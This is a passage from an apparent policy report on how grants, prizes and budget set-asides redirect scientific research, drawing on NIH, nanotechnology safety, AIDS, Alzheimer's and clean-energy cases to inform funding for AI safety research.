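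Myers used software to score how closely each call matched the earlier papers of each scientist who might apply, giving more weight to rare topics that both mentioned. In the model, a scientist applies if the expected gain exceeds the cost of applying. The gain depends on the money, the number of rivals and the fit with earlier work, and the cost also depends on the fit. Because calls differ in the money they offer and in how well they fit each scientist, the pattern of applications shows how much extra money makes up for a given loss of fit.

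Grants can draw scientists into a new subject, but it takes a lot of money. According to the abstract of Myers's working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), shifting a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. These figures imply a starting grant of about $330,000 a year, close to the average new NIH award at the time.

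One standard deviation is a small move. In the appendix to the published study, Myers gives examples of what a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys might work on next. A close project would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. A typical one, a standard deviation further away, would be a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. The virologist would need an expected grant of about $1.3 million a year to choose the DNA vaccine over the dengue trial at $330,000, although the two projects look nearly the same to most outsiders. A new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses is another standard deviation away. If the fourfold ratio held again, that project would need over $5 million a year, but the estimate comes from smaller moves and may not apply to one this large.

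Most applicants to a directed call therefore already do similar work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) notes that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call has about 100 times as large an effect on a scientist's chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile. Even scientists whose work is closer to the call than most of their colleagues' work will usually ignore it.

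Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimated that it takes about $4 million to get a typical scientist to change their work by 30%, which is more than NIH pays under any of its common grants. Yet changes of that size are common in the data, presumably because many scientists move for reasons other than money, such as curiosity or a stalled project. A funder who can find scientists who already want to move should therefore pay much less.

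The estimate could also be too high or too low because NIH doesn't choose its topics at random. NIH staff told Myers that they use directed calls to fill gaps, which are often subjects that scientists like less. If such calls also offered more money, the estimate would understate how much money draws scientists in. Requests from Congress could have the opposite effect, since they tend to follow lobbying for diseases where the scientific opportunities are good. The model controls for competition and some features of each call, but it can't control for everything that makes a topic attractive.

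Myers has more direct evidence on what happens after the award. Two equally good proposals can have different chances of winning because one competes for a tighter NIH budget. Myers compared such applicants to separate the effect of the money from the quality of the scientist. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. But both effects faded after four or five years, so a directed call seems to keep scientists on its subject only for about as long as the money lasts.

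Paying scientists to switch subjects can still be a good use of money. Directed calls attracted more productive scientists, and Myers thinks this may more than offset the cost of getting them to switch. The earlier working paper concluded more cautiously that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were quite similar. Both versions suggest that the usual $2–3 million call is too small to redirect a scientist's career.

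Restricting funding can also redirect research. *The Direction of Biomedical Science* (Myers, 2016) describes a study by Furman and colleagues, who compared American and foreign scientists before and after President Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research in 2001. The Americans' output on the subject fell 30–40% behind, then recovered, largely because they worked with collaborators abroad. Scientists who wanted to stay in the subject found a way to do so despite the limits, much as those who take directed grants return to their old interests.

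Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, presented American academics with hypothetical grants with randomly chosen features and asked how each grant would change their research. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Researchers without a permanent job have to worry about their next job however long the grant lasts. These are survey answers, though, and people may take fewer risks in practice than they say they would.

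### Why moving is expensive

A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, and a lab that changes subject may need several. Scientists who change subject also have to learn new material, in biomedicine and in other fields. Gautheron (2023) used the abstracts of 186,162 papers to follow 2,094 high-energy physicists from 2000 to 2019, and found that the effort of learning new material affected how they shifted their research as the field changed. They tended to move to topics where their existing knowledge was still useful.

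Researchers who move far from their earlier work also tend to produce less influential research. Hill and co-authors measured this across millions of papers and patents in *The pivot penalty in research* (2025). They compared the journals a paper cites with those its author cited in earlier work. The less the two overlap, the larger the "pivot". In nearly all fields, impact fell steeply as pivots grew, and this penalty has increased over the past five decades.

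Hill and co-authors also looked at outside shocks, including the Covid-19 pandemic, which drew many researchers into unfamiliar work whatever their recent record. Those who moved further still did worse. This greatly weakens the objection that people may leave a subject because they were already doing badly in it, though a shock doesn't remove every difference between those who move and those who stay.

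In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an outside reviewer of the working paper thought that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the pattern, and wanted more attention to the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields. In AI, a measure based on venues could miss a large change of subject, because a researcher who goes from making image classifiers more accurate to looking for deception in language models may keep citing the same conferences.

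A pivot penalty measures influence, mostly through citations. The funder cares about the value of the work, so the penalty also doesn't show that the move was a mistake. A mediocre paper on a problem that almost nobody studies might be worth more than a good one on a crowded problem. But the researcher still gets fewer citations and needs some reason to accept that.

The penalty for changing fields begins before researchers have built a reputation. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people applying to PhD programmes outside their original discipline were at a disadvantage in admissions. Those who got in were less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to have exceptional careers, so the study doesn't support the idea that outsiders' occasional brilliance makes up for their failures.

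A letter of recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline removed about three quarters of the admissions penalty. This evidence is only suggestive, since a student with such a letter has probably already done some work in the field. But if the link is even partly causal, an introduction to the right supervisor may help a newcomer more than a larger stipend. Entry seems to depend on more than money later in careers too. Myers cites research showing that after a scientist died prematurely, people from neighbouring fields moved into that scientist's field. The deaths brought the newcomers no money, but may have left fewer gatekeepers.

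### What happens to a topic after a prize

Prizes might draw people into a subject more cheaply than grants, because one award can catch the attention of thousands of scientists. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2020) tested this on 405 prizes awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. The study linked each winner to the topics on which they had published at least ten papers, which gave 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines.

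They matched each of these with five topics from the same discipline that had won no prize. The match had to hold in every one of the ten years before the award and on six measures, including the number of papers, citations, newcomers and leading scientists. The two groups were therefore growing at the same rate until the prize, and began to diverge in the following year. After ten years the gaps were large:

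| Measure | Lead of prizewinning topics after ten years |
|---|---|
| Papers per year | 40% |
| Citations per year | 33% |
| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | 25% |
| Scientists who continued to publish on the topic | 55% |
| Scientists publishing on it for the first time | 37% |
| Highly cited scientists from the wider discipline | 47% |

Nearly half of the newcomers were scientists at the start of their careers, who had little earlier work to abandon when they switched subjects.

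Spread over ten years, the 40% is a growth gap of about 0.034 a year (the natural logarithm of 1.40, divided by ten). The recent gap between safety papers and all others at the three large machine-learning conferences was ten times that. With no other source of growth, an average prize effect would raise the safety share there from 8.3% to about 11% in a decade. This is useful but slow, and the estimate assumes that a prize could affect a whole field as much as it affects one topic.

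Despite the average gain, only 60% of prizewinning topics outgrew their matched topics, when about half would have done so by luck. A funder who endows one prize for one topic therefore has only a slightly better than even chance of seeing it outgrow its match, though the gain is larger if it does.

It is also unclear how much of the growth the prizes caused. Jin and colleagues treat their result as a statistical association. The experts on prize committees may notice that a topic is about to grow quickly before this shows in publication counts, and matching topics on their previous ten years of growth can't rule this out. A smaller problem is that the threshold of ten papers seems to include papers the winner wrote after the prize, which would favour topics that stayed productive.

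Money doesn't seem to explain the growth. Jin and colleagues could check NIH grants for 2,853 of the topics, and funding stayed flat after the prize even though the topics grew. Topics grew only slightly more after prizes with cash than after prizes without it. They grew most after prizes for recent work, followed by prizes confined to one discipline. If prizes do cause growth, it is probably because scientists learn from them which topics their colleagues respect. A safety funder might draw in more researchers with a respected machine learning award for recent work than with a large cash prize for lifetime achievement.

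A prize can also attract people to the wrong part of a subject. Myers's 2016 review gives the example of two diseases whose cures would each be sure to earn a Nobel Prize. Scientists will crowd into research on the one that is easier to cure, even if curing the other would save more lives. A prize for "the best AI safety paper" would have the same defect, because entrants would choose problems that yield good results quickly.

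### Who gets the money when researchers are scarce

Grants and prizes can move existing scientists between subjects, but a whole field can only grow if new people join it. Training a biomedical scientist takes five to fifteen years after a first degree. If a government suddenly spends more, labs have to compete for existing researchers, and salaries rise before output does.

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used American wage data to show that scientists' pay rose when federal spending on research and development (R&D) rose, especially in subjects related to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Most R&D spending goes on salaries. According to Myers's account of the results, pay rose by 4–5% for every 10% increase in government spending. If pay rises by 4.5%, a programme that spends its whole budget on salaries can hire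 only 5.3% more people with a 10% larger budget. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what R&D policy achieves could be 30–50% too high.

The rise in pay also affects employers who get no money from the government. A computer manufacturer without a federal contract still has to match the salaries that defence contractors offer its electrical engineers. It can then afford less research of its own, an effect Goolsbee calls crowding out.

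Bound and colleagues later found no such rise in science faculty pay, using newer and more detailed data. They suggested that Goolsbee had picked up a general increase in graduates' wages during the same period. That can't be the whole explanation. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* points out that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who are also graduates but had little to do with defence, got no such raise. A more likely explanation is that universities change salaries slowly, so extra demand raises pay in industry first.

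Crowding out may not last either. The think tank ITIF (2019) describes a study by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen of the increase in defence research in rich countries after 2001. The study found that a 10% rise in public spending on this research led to a 4.3% rise in private R&D spending, whereas Goolsbee's argument implies a fall. Government money can evidently attract private money to a subject, perhaps because it creates knowledge that firms can use and customers they can sell to. How long this takes matters to a funder, because a shortage of trained people is worst in the first few years.

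### When the growth stops

The doubling of the NIH budget shows how a burst of money affects young researchers. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress raised the budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion a year, a real increase of 76%. Growth then almost stopped, and by 2007 the budget was 6.6% below its 2004 level after adjusting for consumer prices, and nearly 11% below it after adjusting for biomedical research costs.

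Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, traced the effect on applications for new grants:

| Year | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Success rate at first submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 14,814 | 3,476 | 23.5% | 18.7% |
| 2003 | 18,738 | 4,526 | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| 2006 | 22,150 | 3,612 | 16.3% | 7.9% |
| 2007 | 20,651 | 3,961 | 19.2% | 8.4% |

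The number of awards rose by 30% during the boom and then fell by 20% in three years, while applications kept rising. Scientists who feared losing their labs sent in more proposals, which lowered everybody's chances and took up more of their colleagues' reviewing time. Young scientists had the most to lose, because labs had used the extra money to hire postdocs (researchers with a PhD on temporary contracts) but the number of permanent posts hadn't kept up. In the 1970s about three quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20–30% of the larger group in the 2000s to get academic research jobs.

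They don't blame the doubling for everything. Young scientists had been losing ground for decades, and the average age at a first major NIH grant rose from 35 in 1970 to 43 in 2005. But NIH didn't use the extra money to reverse this, and the problem has persisted. In Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants*, a former head of NIH's external funding discusses why researchers now wait until their mid-40s for a first independent award and why NIH funds only about 10% of applications, down from 60%.

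The crash in opportunities follows from simple arithmetic, even if nobody cuts the budget. Freeman and Van Reenen borrow a model from investment in machinery:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t − 1)

K is the number of active researchers, I is the number who join each year, and δ is the fraction who leave each year. Suppose a field of 1,000 researchers loses 5% a year, so 50 newcomers a year keep it steady. If it grows by 200 people a year to double in five years, it needs 250 newcomers in the first year and 290 in the fifth. Once it reaches 2,000, it needs only 100 a year to stay that size. Openings for newcomers therefore fall by about two thirds in a single year, even though the field is at its largest.

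Spreading the same growth over ten years makes the fall in newcomers gentler, from 195 to 100. It also reduces total disruption if disruption grows faster than the size of the change. For example, if each year's disruption is proportional to the square of that year's growth, adding 100 people a year for ten years causes half as much disruption as adding 200 a year for five. Freeman and Van Reenen therefore want governments to choose a sustainable level of research, approach it smoothly, and hold some money back to bridge gaps between grants.

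Tham (2020) shows why it matters to bridge gaps between grants. When NIH was late in renewing a grant, the affected labs cut their monthly spending by an average of over 20% in the two years around the delay, and by over 90% at the lowest point. Most of the cut was in payments to staff. A funder that left a subject altogether would presumably do more damage than these delays to renewable grants.

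Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that the near-doubling of the NIH budget increased research output. American biomedical publications kept growing at a steady rate, and their share of all American science papers didn't rise. They also cite Jacob and Lefgren, who compared scientists who narrowly won NIH grants between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed them. Winning led to only slightly more publications, though the effect was larger for younger scientists. Without knowing what would have happened otherwise, nobody can rule out that the extra money led to better papers instead of more of them. But nearly doubling a budget should have some visible effect, and it is hard to see one in these results.

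### A small field beside a large one

AI safety is small and growing fast, and most of its potential recruits already work in other parts of machine learning. The biomedical results suggest that new money will go first to the researchers who can call their current work safety research with little adjustment, which means people who already study how models work inside or how to train them to follow instructions. The conference papers fit this prediction, because their mix of topics is lopsided, with very little on control or biological risk. A broad call for safety proposals would probably make the mix more lopsided. To get work on biological risk, a funder would have to write a narrow call and pay more per project, or look for biologists instead of machine-learning researchers.

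Supply should be less of a problem than Goolsbee's results suggest, at least for junior staff. The United States can't quickly double its number of physicists, but McAleese estimates that technical safety research has only about 600 full-time equivalents, and the neighbouring field produces more than ten thousand papers a year at three conferences alone. Doubling the safety field would take a small fraction of that field's researchers. Experienced supervisors are harder to find, because the subject hardly existed ten years ago. Extra money is therefore likely to raise the pay of senior researchers first, while newcomers wait for supervision.

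Crowding out also works differently when the aim is to raise a share. If a safety funder bids researchers away from capabilities work, safety research grows and other AI research shrinks, and both changes raise safety's share. But companies can bid for the same researchers, and they have far more money for capabilities research than anyone has for safety. Each time they raise salaries, a safety grant of fixed size pays for fewer people.

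AI safety is more exposed to a sudden stop in growth than biomedicine was. McAleese's totals imply that the number of technical safety staff grew by about 26% a year. If 5% of staff leave each year, the field needs newcomers equal to about 31% of its staff to keep growing at that rate. If growth stopped, it would need only 5%, so openings would fall by about five sixths. Many people who couldn't find a position could go back to ordinary machine-learning jobs, which makes the risk easier to bear for them than for a 40-year-old cell biologist. But the field would then lose them and whatever the funder had spent on training them.

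Of Myers's findings, the size of the switching costs is the least likely to apply to AI safety. A machine-learning researcher who turns to safety can often keep her software, her computers and her conferences, and many experiments take weeks, whereas a vaccine trial takes years. Some researchers also believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they may accept a pay cut to work on preventing it. Both differences should lower the switching costs. On the other hand, a scientist at a company has less freedom to choose her topic than a professor with an NIH grant. She would have to resign to switch topics on a grant, though her manager can reassign her whole team in a week.

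AI also changes faster than biomedicine, where an effect that fades after four or five years looks temporary. The safety share at the three conferences rose from 1.0% to 8.3% between 2022 and 2026, so four years of a researcher's attention can cover most of the period in which a problem matters. A funder who expects dangerous capabilities soon has less reason to worry that researchers will later move to other subjects, and more reason to worry about how long they take to become useful.

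## What happened when other fields reserved money for safety or another priority?

Governments have often tried to protect a neglected subject by promising it money in advance. The strictest way is a *set-aside*, a fixed fraction of a research budget reserved for one purpose. American research on the ethics of genetics has had a set-aside since 1990, and AIDS research had one for about 25 years. Campaigners asked for a set-aside for nanotechnology safety but didn't get it. Alzheimer's research grew on money that Congress added year by year, and clean-energy research had only a pledge. The set-asides kept money in their subjects for decades but did much less to ensure that it funded the right projects or that anybody used the results.

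### Ethics research in the Human Genome Project

James Watson, who ran the Human Genome Project at NIH, created its ethics programme in reply to a reporter's question at a press conference. According to *Self-Critical Federal Science*, he decided on his own to reserve 3–5% of the budget for studies of the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genetics. Congress soon required this by law, setting the share at 3% and later at 5%. The Department of Energy, NIH's partner in the project, reserved 3% of its genome budget and spent it mostly on education and policy research.

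The rule is still in force two decades after the project ended. ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) puts the current minimum at 5% of the outside grants budget of the National Human Genome Research Institute, the part of NIH that continues the work. In 2023 this came to $23.53 million, which implies a grants budget of about $471 million.

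The money has paid for research on genetic privacy, discrimination by insurers and employers, the use of genetic tests in medicine, and informed consent. It also trained people to do this research, and a field that hardly existed in 1990 now has scholars in many countries. The set-aside is probably a major reason for the amount of American work. Scholars had discussed the social effects of genetics since the 1970s, but no funder had guaranteed them money. Without the set-aside, it seems very unlikely that a genetics institute would have spent 5% of its grants on philosophers and lawyers every year for three decades.

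It is less clear whether the research influenced anything. Early critics feared that geneticists and doctors would regard it as a political necessity with no bearing on their own work. But Hoke reported in *Genome Project Ethics Office Is Achieving New Prominence In National Policy Debates* that the office's influence on policymakers was growing as its first results came in. Genetic discrimination was one of the programme's original subjects, and in 2008 Congress banned health insurers and employers from practising it. However, the law came 18 years after the programme began and had many other supporters, so it is weak evidence that the research made the difference.

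There is even less evidence that the ethics research influenced the science. The set-aside required the institute to fund this research, but geneticists didn't have to change their experiments in response. The ethics researchers also rely on grants from the institute whose work they study, and scholars still disagree about whether they can serve the public well under that arrangement.

A set-aside also stops raising the share once the funder has met it. From then on, the ethics budget grows at the same rate as the rest. The law lets the genome institute spend more than 5%, but in 2023 it spent only the minimum.

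### Nanotechnology without a minimum

Nanotechnology means making and controlling materials at a scale of 1 to 100 nanometres (a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick). Familiar substances can behave differently at this size. For instance, copper becomes transparent and gold speeds up chemical reactions. The United States set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001 to coordinate research across federal agencies. Like AI, nanotechnology reached consumers before anyone understood its risks well, and the agencies that promoted it also paid for most of the public research on its dangers.

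People worried that very small particles could enter cells or cross from the blood into the brain. *Nanotechnology and Environmental, Health, and Safety* (Sargent, 2009) also describes the sceptics' arguments that manufacturers often embed the particles in other materials, that many particles clump into larger ones, and that people have always breathed in natural nanoparticles from fires and sea spray. Even so, two reviews that Congress ordered concluded that nobody could assess the risks rigorously without more research.

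Federal agencies report what they spend on environmental, health and safety research, which here means research on the risks of nanotechnology:

| Fiscal year | Reported safety funding | Share of federal nanotechnology funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $8.5 million | under 1% |
| 2006 | $37.7 million | 3% |
| 2007 | $48.3 million | 3% |
| 2008 | $67.9 million | 4% |
| 2009 | $74.5 million | 4% |
| 2010 | $90.2 million | 5% |
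| 2024 | $53.9 million | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | $49.1 million | 2.3% |
| 2026 (proposed) | $15.5 million | 1.1% |

The 2004 figure is an official estimate that the Environmental Defense Fund quoted when it asked for $100 million a year. Agencies began to report safety research separately only in 2005, so some of the increase by 2006 may come from better counting. The last three rows cover a category that the government now calls "responsible development" and are not strictly comparable with the earlier rows.

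Campaigners thought that even the rising share was far too low. Denison (2007), a scientist at the same environmental group, asked Congress for at least 10%, explicitly excluding research on useful applications. Some companies agreed. Foresight Institute's *Nanodynamics joins call for 10% nano funds for safety* lists the chemical company DuPont and a smaller nanotechnology firm as supporters. The smaller firm's chief executive thought the government should lead because it was the largest investor.

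Maynard (2008), in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, also asked for 10% but explained what it would buy. He calculated that answering the most urgent questions from regulators and industry would take at least $50 million a year of tightly targeted research. The rest would fund exploratory work on risks that nobody had yet identified. Physics Today's *Lawmakers fret over health, safety impacts of nanotechnology* put the cost of that work at another $100 million, which brought the total to $150 million, about a tenth of the budget.

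Congress never adopted the minimum, and the Initiative couldn't impose one because it had no research budget of its own and no power to tell an agency what to study. Some environmental and industry groups wanted to give it both. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, judged in *Nanotechnology* (2008) that this would be difficult because the money for federal research sits in the budgets of more than 20 agencies.

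The share rose for a while anyway, with a growth gap of about 0.13 a year between 2006 and 2010, which is quite good for a programme with no target. Some of the growth came from counting more agencies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission first appeared in the totals in 2009 and accounted for $7.8 million of the $52.5 million increase by 2010, though the FDA had been doing such research since 2004.

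More than half of the increase came from NIH and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which both exist to protect health or the environment. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the largest funder of safety research in 2006, added only $6 million. In 2006, the EPA spent 82% of its nanotechnology money on safety, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) spent all of its money on safety, and NSF spent 6%. A government can therefore raise the safety share without a set-aside by giving more of the money to agencies whose job is to prevent harm.

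Without a minimum, though, the gains were easy to lose. The EPA's spending fell from $17.1 million in 2010 to $4.3 million in 2024. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) proposes to cut nanotechnology research as a whole by 36% from its 2024 level and responsible development by 71%, with nothing for NIOSH. A 5% minimum would have reserved $72 million of that budget for safety instead of $15.5 million.

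### Which nanotechnology projects counted as safety

In its 2008 review, GAO checked whether the 119 projects that five agencies had reported as safety projects for 2006 were really about safety. Its staff independently read each project's abstract or grant application, discussed the doubtful ones with the agencies, and changed their minds where the agencies had good evidence. GAO rejected 22 projects worth $6.5 million, or 18% of the money. NSF had funded 20 of the 22.

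Many of the rejected projects used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards, such as better water filters or sensors for toxic gases in the workplace. These might well make people safer, but they don't show whether nanotechnology itself is dangerous. NSF (2006) had told Congress that its safety figure, about 7% of its nanotechnology budget, covered both "implications and applications".

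This relabelling could happen without dishonesty. Until 2004 the Initiative had a category for nanotechnology that improves the environment. The categories that replaced it had no place for such work, so programme managers who were still funding water filters put them under safety because no other category fitted better. The White House budget office saw only each agency's totals, so it couldn't detect the relabelling.

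Agencies also left out some research that helped people understand risk. An NIH project to deliver drugs with nanoparticles has to find out whether the particles are toxic and where they collect in the body, but NIH counted such projects as medicine. The National Institute of Standards and Technology complained that GAO had said too little about how much of the institute's measurement work made safety research possible. So even though the official total was too high as a count of research meant to study risk, it may have missed much of the research that taught people something about it.

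The four available figures for 2006 differ by a factor of five:

| What the figure counts | Amount | Share of federal nanotechnology funding |
|---|---|---|
| Research highly relevant to risk, according to Maynard | $13 million | 1% |
| Projects mainly about risk at five agencies, according to GAO | $30.5 million | 2.3% |
| Agencies' reported total | $37.7 million | 2.9% |
| The Initiative's wider count of risk-related research, as Maynard describes it | about $65 million | 5% |

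The definition would have mattered just as much under a set-aside. If agencies had met a 10% minimum with the same mix of projects, the share would have been 8.2% by GAO's standard and 3.4% by Maynard's. Agencies would also have had a reason to stretch the definition, a reason they did not have in 2006.

The White House science office accepted most of GAO's findings but replied that people could reasonably classify such projects in different ways. It thought agencies already had plenty of guidance and doubted that more would improve the research. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) repeated the exercise on 236 projects from 2010 and found that 43, again 18%, were not clearly about risk. The government had still not updated its guidance. NSF staff said they reported a project as safety research if it had some relevance to safety, though the official definition required safety to be its main purpose.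 NIOSH and the FDA counted all their nanotechnology research as safety research because of their missions.

Relabelling inflated reported safety funding by about a fifth, but it can't explain why that funding more than doubled, because the proportion of doubtful projects was the same in both years. This is somewhat encouraging for counts of AI safety papers, though agencies might have relabelled more if they had been promised a reward for reporting a higher number.

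A larger share didn't by itself direct money to the most important questions. Of the 25 projects on the environment that GAO accepted for 2006, three addressed the need that an interagency group later ranked first, and 11 addressed the one it ranked fourth. No project studied the general public's exposure to nanomaterials. The agencies couldn't have followed the ranking because it didn't exist yet, but the pattern resembles the crowding in AI safety.

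The research did produce knowledge that regulators could use. By 2010 the agencies had 193 projects that GAO accepted, which most often studied carbon nanotubes, silver particles and titanium dioxide. NIOSH concluded that very fine titanium dioxide may cause cancer in workers who inhale it. An FDA study found that the titanium dioxide particles in sunscreen were unlikely to get far through the skin. The EPA found clear evidence that silver particles, which manufacturers put in socks and food packaging, are toxic to organisms in water and soil. Regulators also told GAO that regular meetings with the research agencies let them influence projects early.

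It is much harder to find a case where safety results changed what the main programme developed. Environmental Defense Fund's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Needs Fundamental Restructuring to Effectively Address Nano Risks* blames the Initiative's two roles, arguing that a body that has to promote a technology will tend to neglect its dangers. The Initiative had no rule reserving money for safety, so its record can't show what such a rule would have achieved. A mixture of public concern, pressure from Congress and separate reporting probably raised the share spent on safety, which fell back after 2010.

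### A tenth of the NIH budget for AIDS

In the early 1990s, NIH and Congress agreed to reserve 10% of NIH's budget for AIDS research, the same share that the nanotechnology campaigners wanted. At the time, AIDS patients survived for less than a year on average, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Less funding for AIDS*. Treatment Action Group's *Countering Threats to AIDS Research at NIH* explains that the 10% was written in the instructions that accompany each year's budget, so Congress could end it by leaving it out of them.

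Reserving 10% of the NIH budget for AIDS research seems to have preserved a share the field had already reached. It also tied AIDS funding to the size of that budget instead of to anything about AIDS. When Congress nearly doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, keeping the share at 10% raised AIDS funding from about $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion a year, whether or not there was twice as much promising AIDS research to fund.

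Some NIH institutes apparently ran out of good AIDS research to fund. *10% of the NIH set aside for AIDS begins to slide* (2018), a blog's copy of a news report, describes institutes that struggled to spend their allocation and sometimes stretched the definition of AIDS research or lowered their standards. This is much weaker evidence than GAO's review of nanotechnology, but NIH's actions in 2015 support it. That year NIH's director, Collins, announced in *Statement on NIH Efforts to Focus Research to End the AIDS Pandemic* that AIDS money would now go only to high-priority AIDS topics, such as vaccines and better treatments. Research with no direct connection to HIV became a lower priority.

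NIH then compared the AIDS grants due for renewal in 2016 with the new priorities and redirected $65 million, according to KFF's *NIH Announces Plans To Drop 10% Budget Set-Aside For HIV/AIDS Research*. This was about 2% of the $3 billion AIDS budget. Because the review covered only one year's renewals, the share of marginal work in the whole budget could have been considerably higher. But a low-priority grant could still have been correctly labelled as AIDS research.

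The set-aside ended mainly because people no longer thought it was fair. American deaths from AIDS had fallen, and the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *What does a disease deserve?* (2015) summarises the complaint that AIDS received more money than diseases that did more harm in the United States, such as heart disease. No other disease had a fixed share. Congress dropped the instruction, and in a news report that the Ghanaian university KNUST reposted, Collins called the argument for keeping it "not a defensible one". AIDS researchers lost their claim on NIH's future growth but kept their existing funding. *American institutes of health AIDS* (2016), another copied news report, reports flat funding of $3 billion, with the same amount expected for 2017.

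The research was a great success. HIV went from almost always fatal to treatable, and the NIH Office of AIDS Research says the work also helped patients with other diseases. The office has an obvious interest in saying so, but few people would dispute it. It is less clear how much the fixed share contributed. In the early 1990s the epidemic was frightening enough that Congress would probably have paid for a large programme anyway. The fixed share must have made more difference later, when deaths had fallen and AIDS would otherwise have had to compete with every other disease for money, but in those years institutes also had trouble spending the money well.

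### Alzheimer's research and its new recruits

Funding for Alzheimer's disease grew faster than a set-aside would have allowed. In 2011, Congress passed a law requiring a national plan, and the government published the first one in 2012. The plan's aims include faster research and better care (Hodes, 2024, *Alzheimer's and Related Dementias Research Update*). Congress added money for Alzheimer's and related dementias each year, but the plan didn't reserve a fraction of any budget for them.

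The Ventura Breeze, a local newspaper, reported that NIH spending on these diseases rose nearly 4.5-fold between 2015 and 2020, to $2.87 billion. That implies spending of about $640 million in 2015. These diseases' share of NIH's budget therefore rose from about 2% to about 7%. The growth gap was roughly 0.25 a year for five years, about twice that of nanotechnology safety between 2006 and 2010.

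Congress also had an estimate of how much money researchers could use. The National Institute on Aging, which leads this work at NIH, prepares a yearly budget based on its scientists' judgement of what further progress would cost. According to Granted AI (2026), a company that serves grant applicants, the institute asked for another $113 million for 2026 and Congress added $100 million. Unlike a fixed percentage, a request like this can shrink when good projects run out.

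The new money reached people new to Alzheimer's research, many of them already established in other fields, so the institute didn't have to wait for a new generation to finish its training. Between 2015 and 2018 it made 860 awards of NIH's standard research grant to 695 Alzheimer's researchers. About 264 of them (38%) were new to the subject. About 156 of these newcomers (59%), more than a fifth of all the grantees, were established scientists who already had NIH funding in another discipline.

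These figures don't show how many of the 264 would have entered the field anyway, and they may overstate how far people moved. Myers found that directed grants mostly attract scientists from neighbouring subjects, so some of the newcomers had probably studied ageing or brain cells for years and only needed to change the disease in their proposals. A count of grantees doesn't show whether their experiments changed too or whether they just relabelled existing work.

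Scientists now know of more than 70 genetic regions associated with Alzheimer's, compared with 10 a decade earlier. The Alzheimer's Association (2026), which campaigns for the funding, also points to several treatments that act on the underlying biology of the disease. Some of this progress would have happened without the increase in funding, because genetic studies became cheaper everywhere and drug companies were already testing some of these treatments in patients before 2015.

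### Mission Innovation's promise to double

At the Paris climate conference in 2015, a group of governments launched an agreement called Mission Innovation. Members promised only to "seek to double" public spending on clean-energy research, development and demonstration within five years, and they faced no penalty if they failed. The target was also an amount rather than a share, so a member could have met it while also doubling its spending on fossil-fuel research.

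Mission Innovation's members measured their own progress, and its *MI Impact Review* (2019) declared them on track. IISD, a policy institute, repeated the members' figure of $4.6 billion a year in extra spending. ITIF's *Omission Innovation 2.0* (2019) compared this figure with data from the International Energy Agency, which showed an increase of only $2.6 billion between 2015 and 2018, against the $9 billion members needed by 2020.

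One reason for the difference is that many governments had chosen low starting figures, which made doubling easy to claim (ITIF 2019). Each government also chose its own priority areas. For example, the 2019 review credits the Netherlands with doubling its spending in three years, but only on research "related" to Mission Innovation. This is relabelling by a whole country, and it's harder to catch than a misfiled water filter because no auditor can read every government's grants.

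Only the United Kingdom met the goal of doubling its spending in five years, according to ITIF's *Mission Innovation Phase 2* (2023), and six countries spent less than before. The 19 members with usable data increased their spending by 16% in total, or about 3% a year, while doubling in five years requires 15% a year. ITIF's *Most Nations Woefully Underinvest in Clean Energy Innovation Despite Pledges* (2023) adds that the increase was even smaller relative to the members' economies. The members dropped the specific target when they renewed the agreement in 2021.

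Even the 16% may have had little to do with the pledge. The United States had raised its spending by nearly 15% by 2019, more than most members, while its government was preparing to leave the Paris climate agreement, so domestic politics evidently mattered more than the pledge. Climate Policy Lab's *The Important Outcomes of Mission Innovation* is more positive and finds that joint public and private ventures can create local centres of innovation. Under Mission Innovation, several members also shared their research spending figures for the first time (Mission Innovation, 2021). Critics can use these figures, but few governments were embarrassed into spending more.

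### What a safety set-aside would need

The five cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any single feature, but they can be compared on the points that matter most for AI:

| Case | Was the rule binding? | Who classified the work? | Were researchers available? | Did the work affect the main programme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome ethics | Yes, by law | The genome institute | Few at first, so the money trained them | Disputed for policy, little sign of it in the science |
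| Nanotechnology safety | No minimum | Each agency | Yes, largely from toxicology and environmental science | Regulators used it, but developers have left little trace of doing so |
| AIDS | Yes, but Congress had to renew it yearly | NIH's institutes and its AIDS office | Yes, though some institutes lacked good projects | Not its purpose, but other patients benefited |
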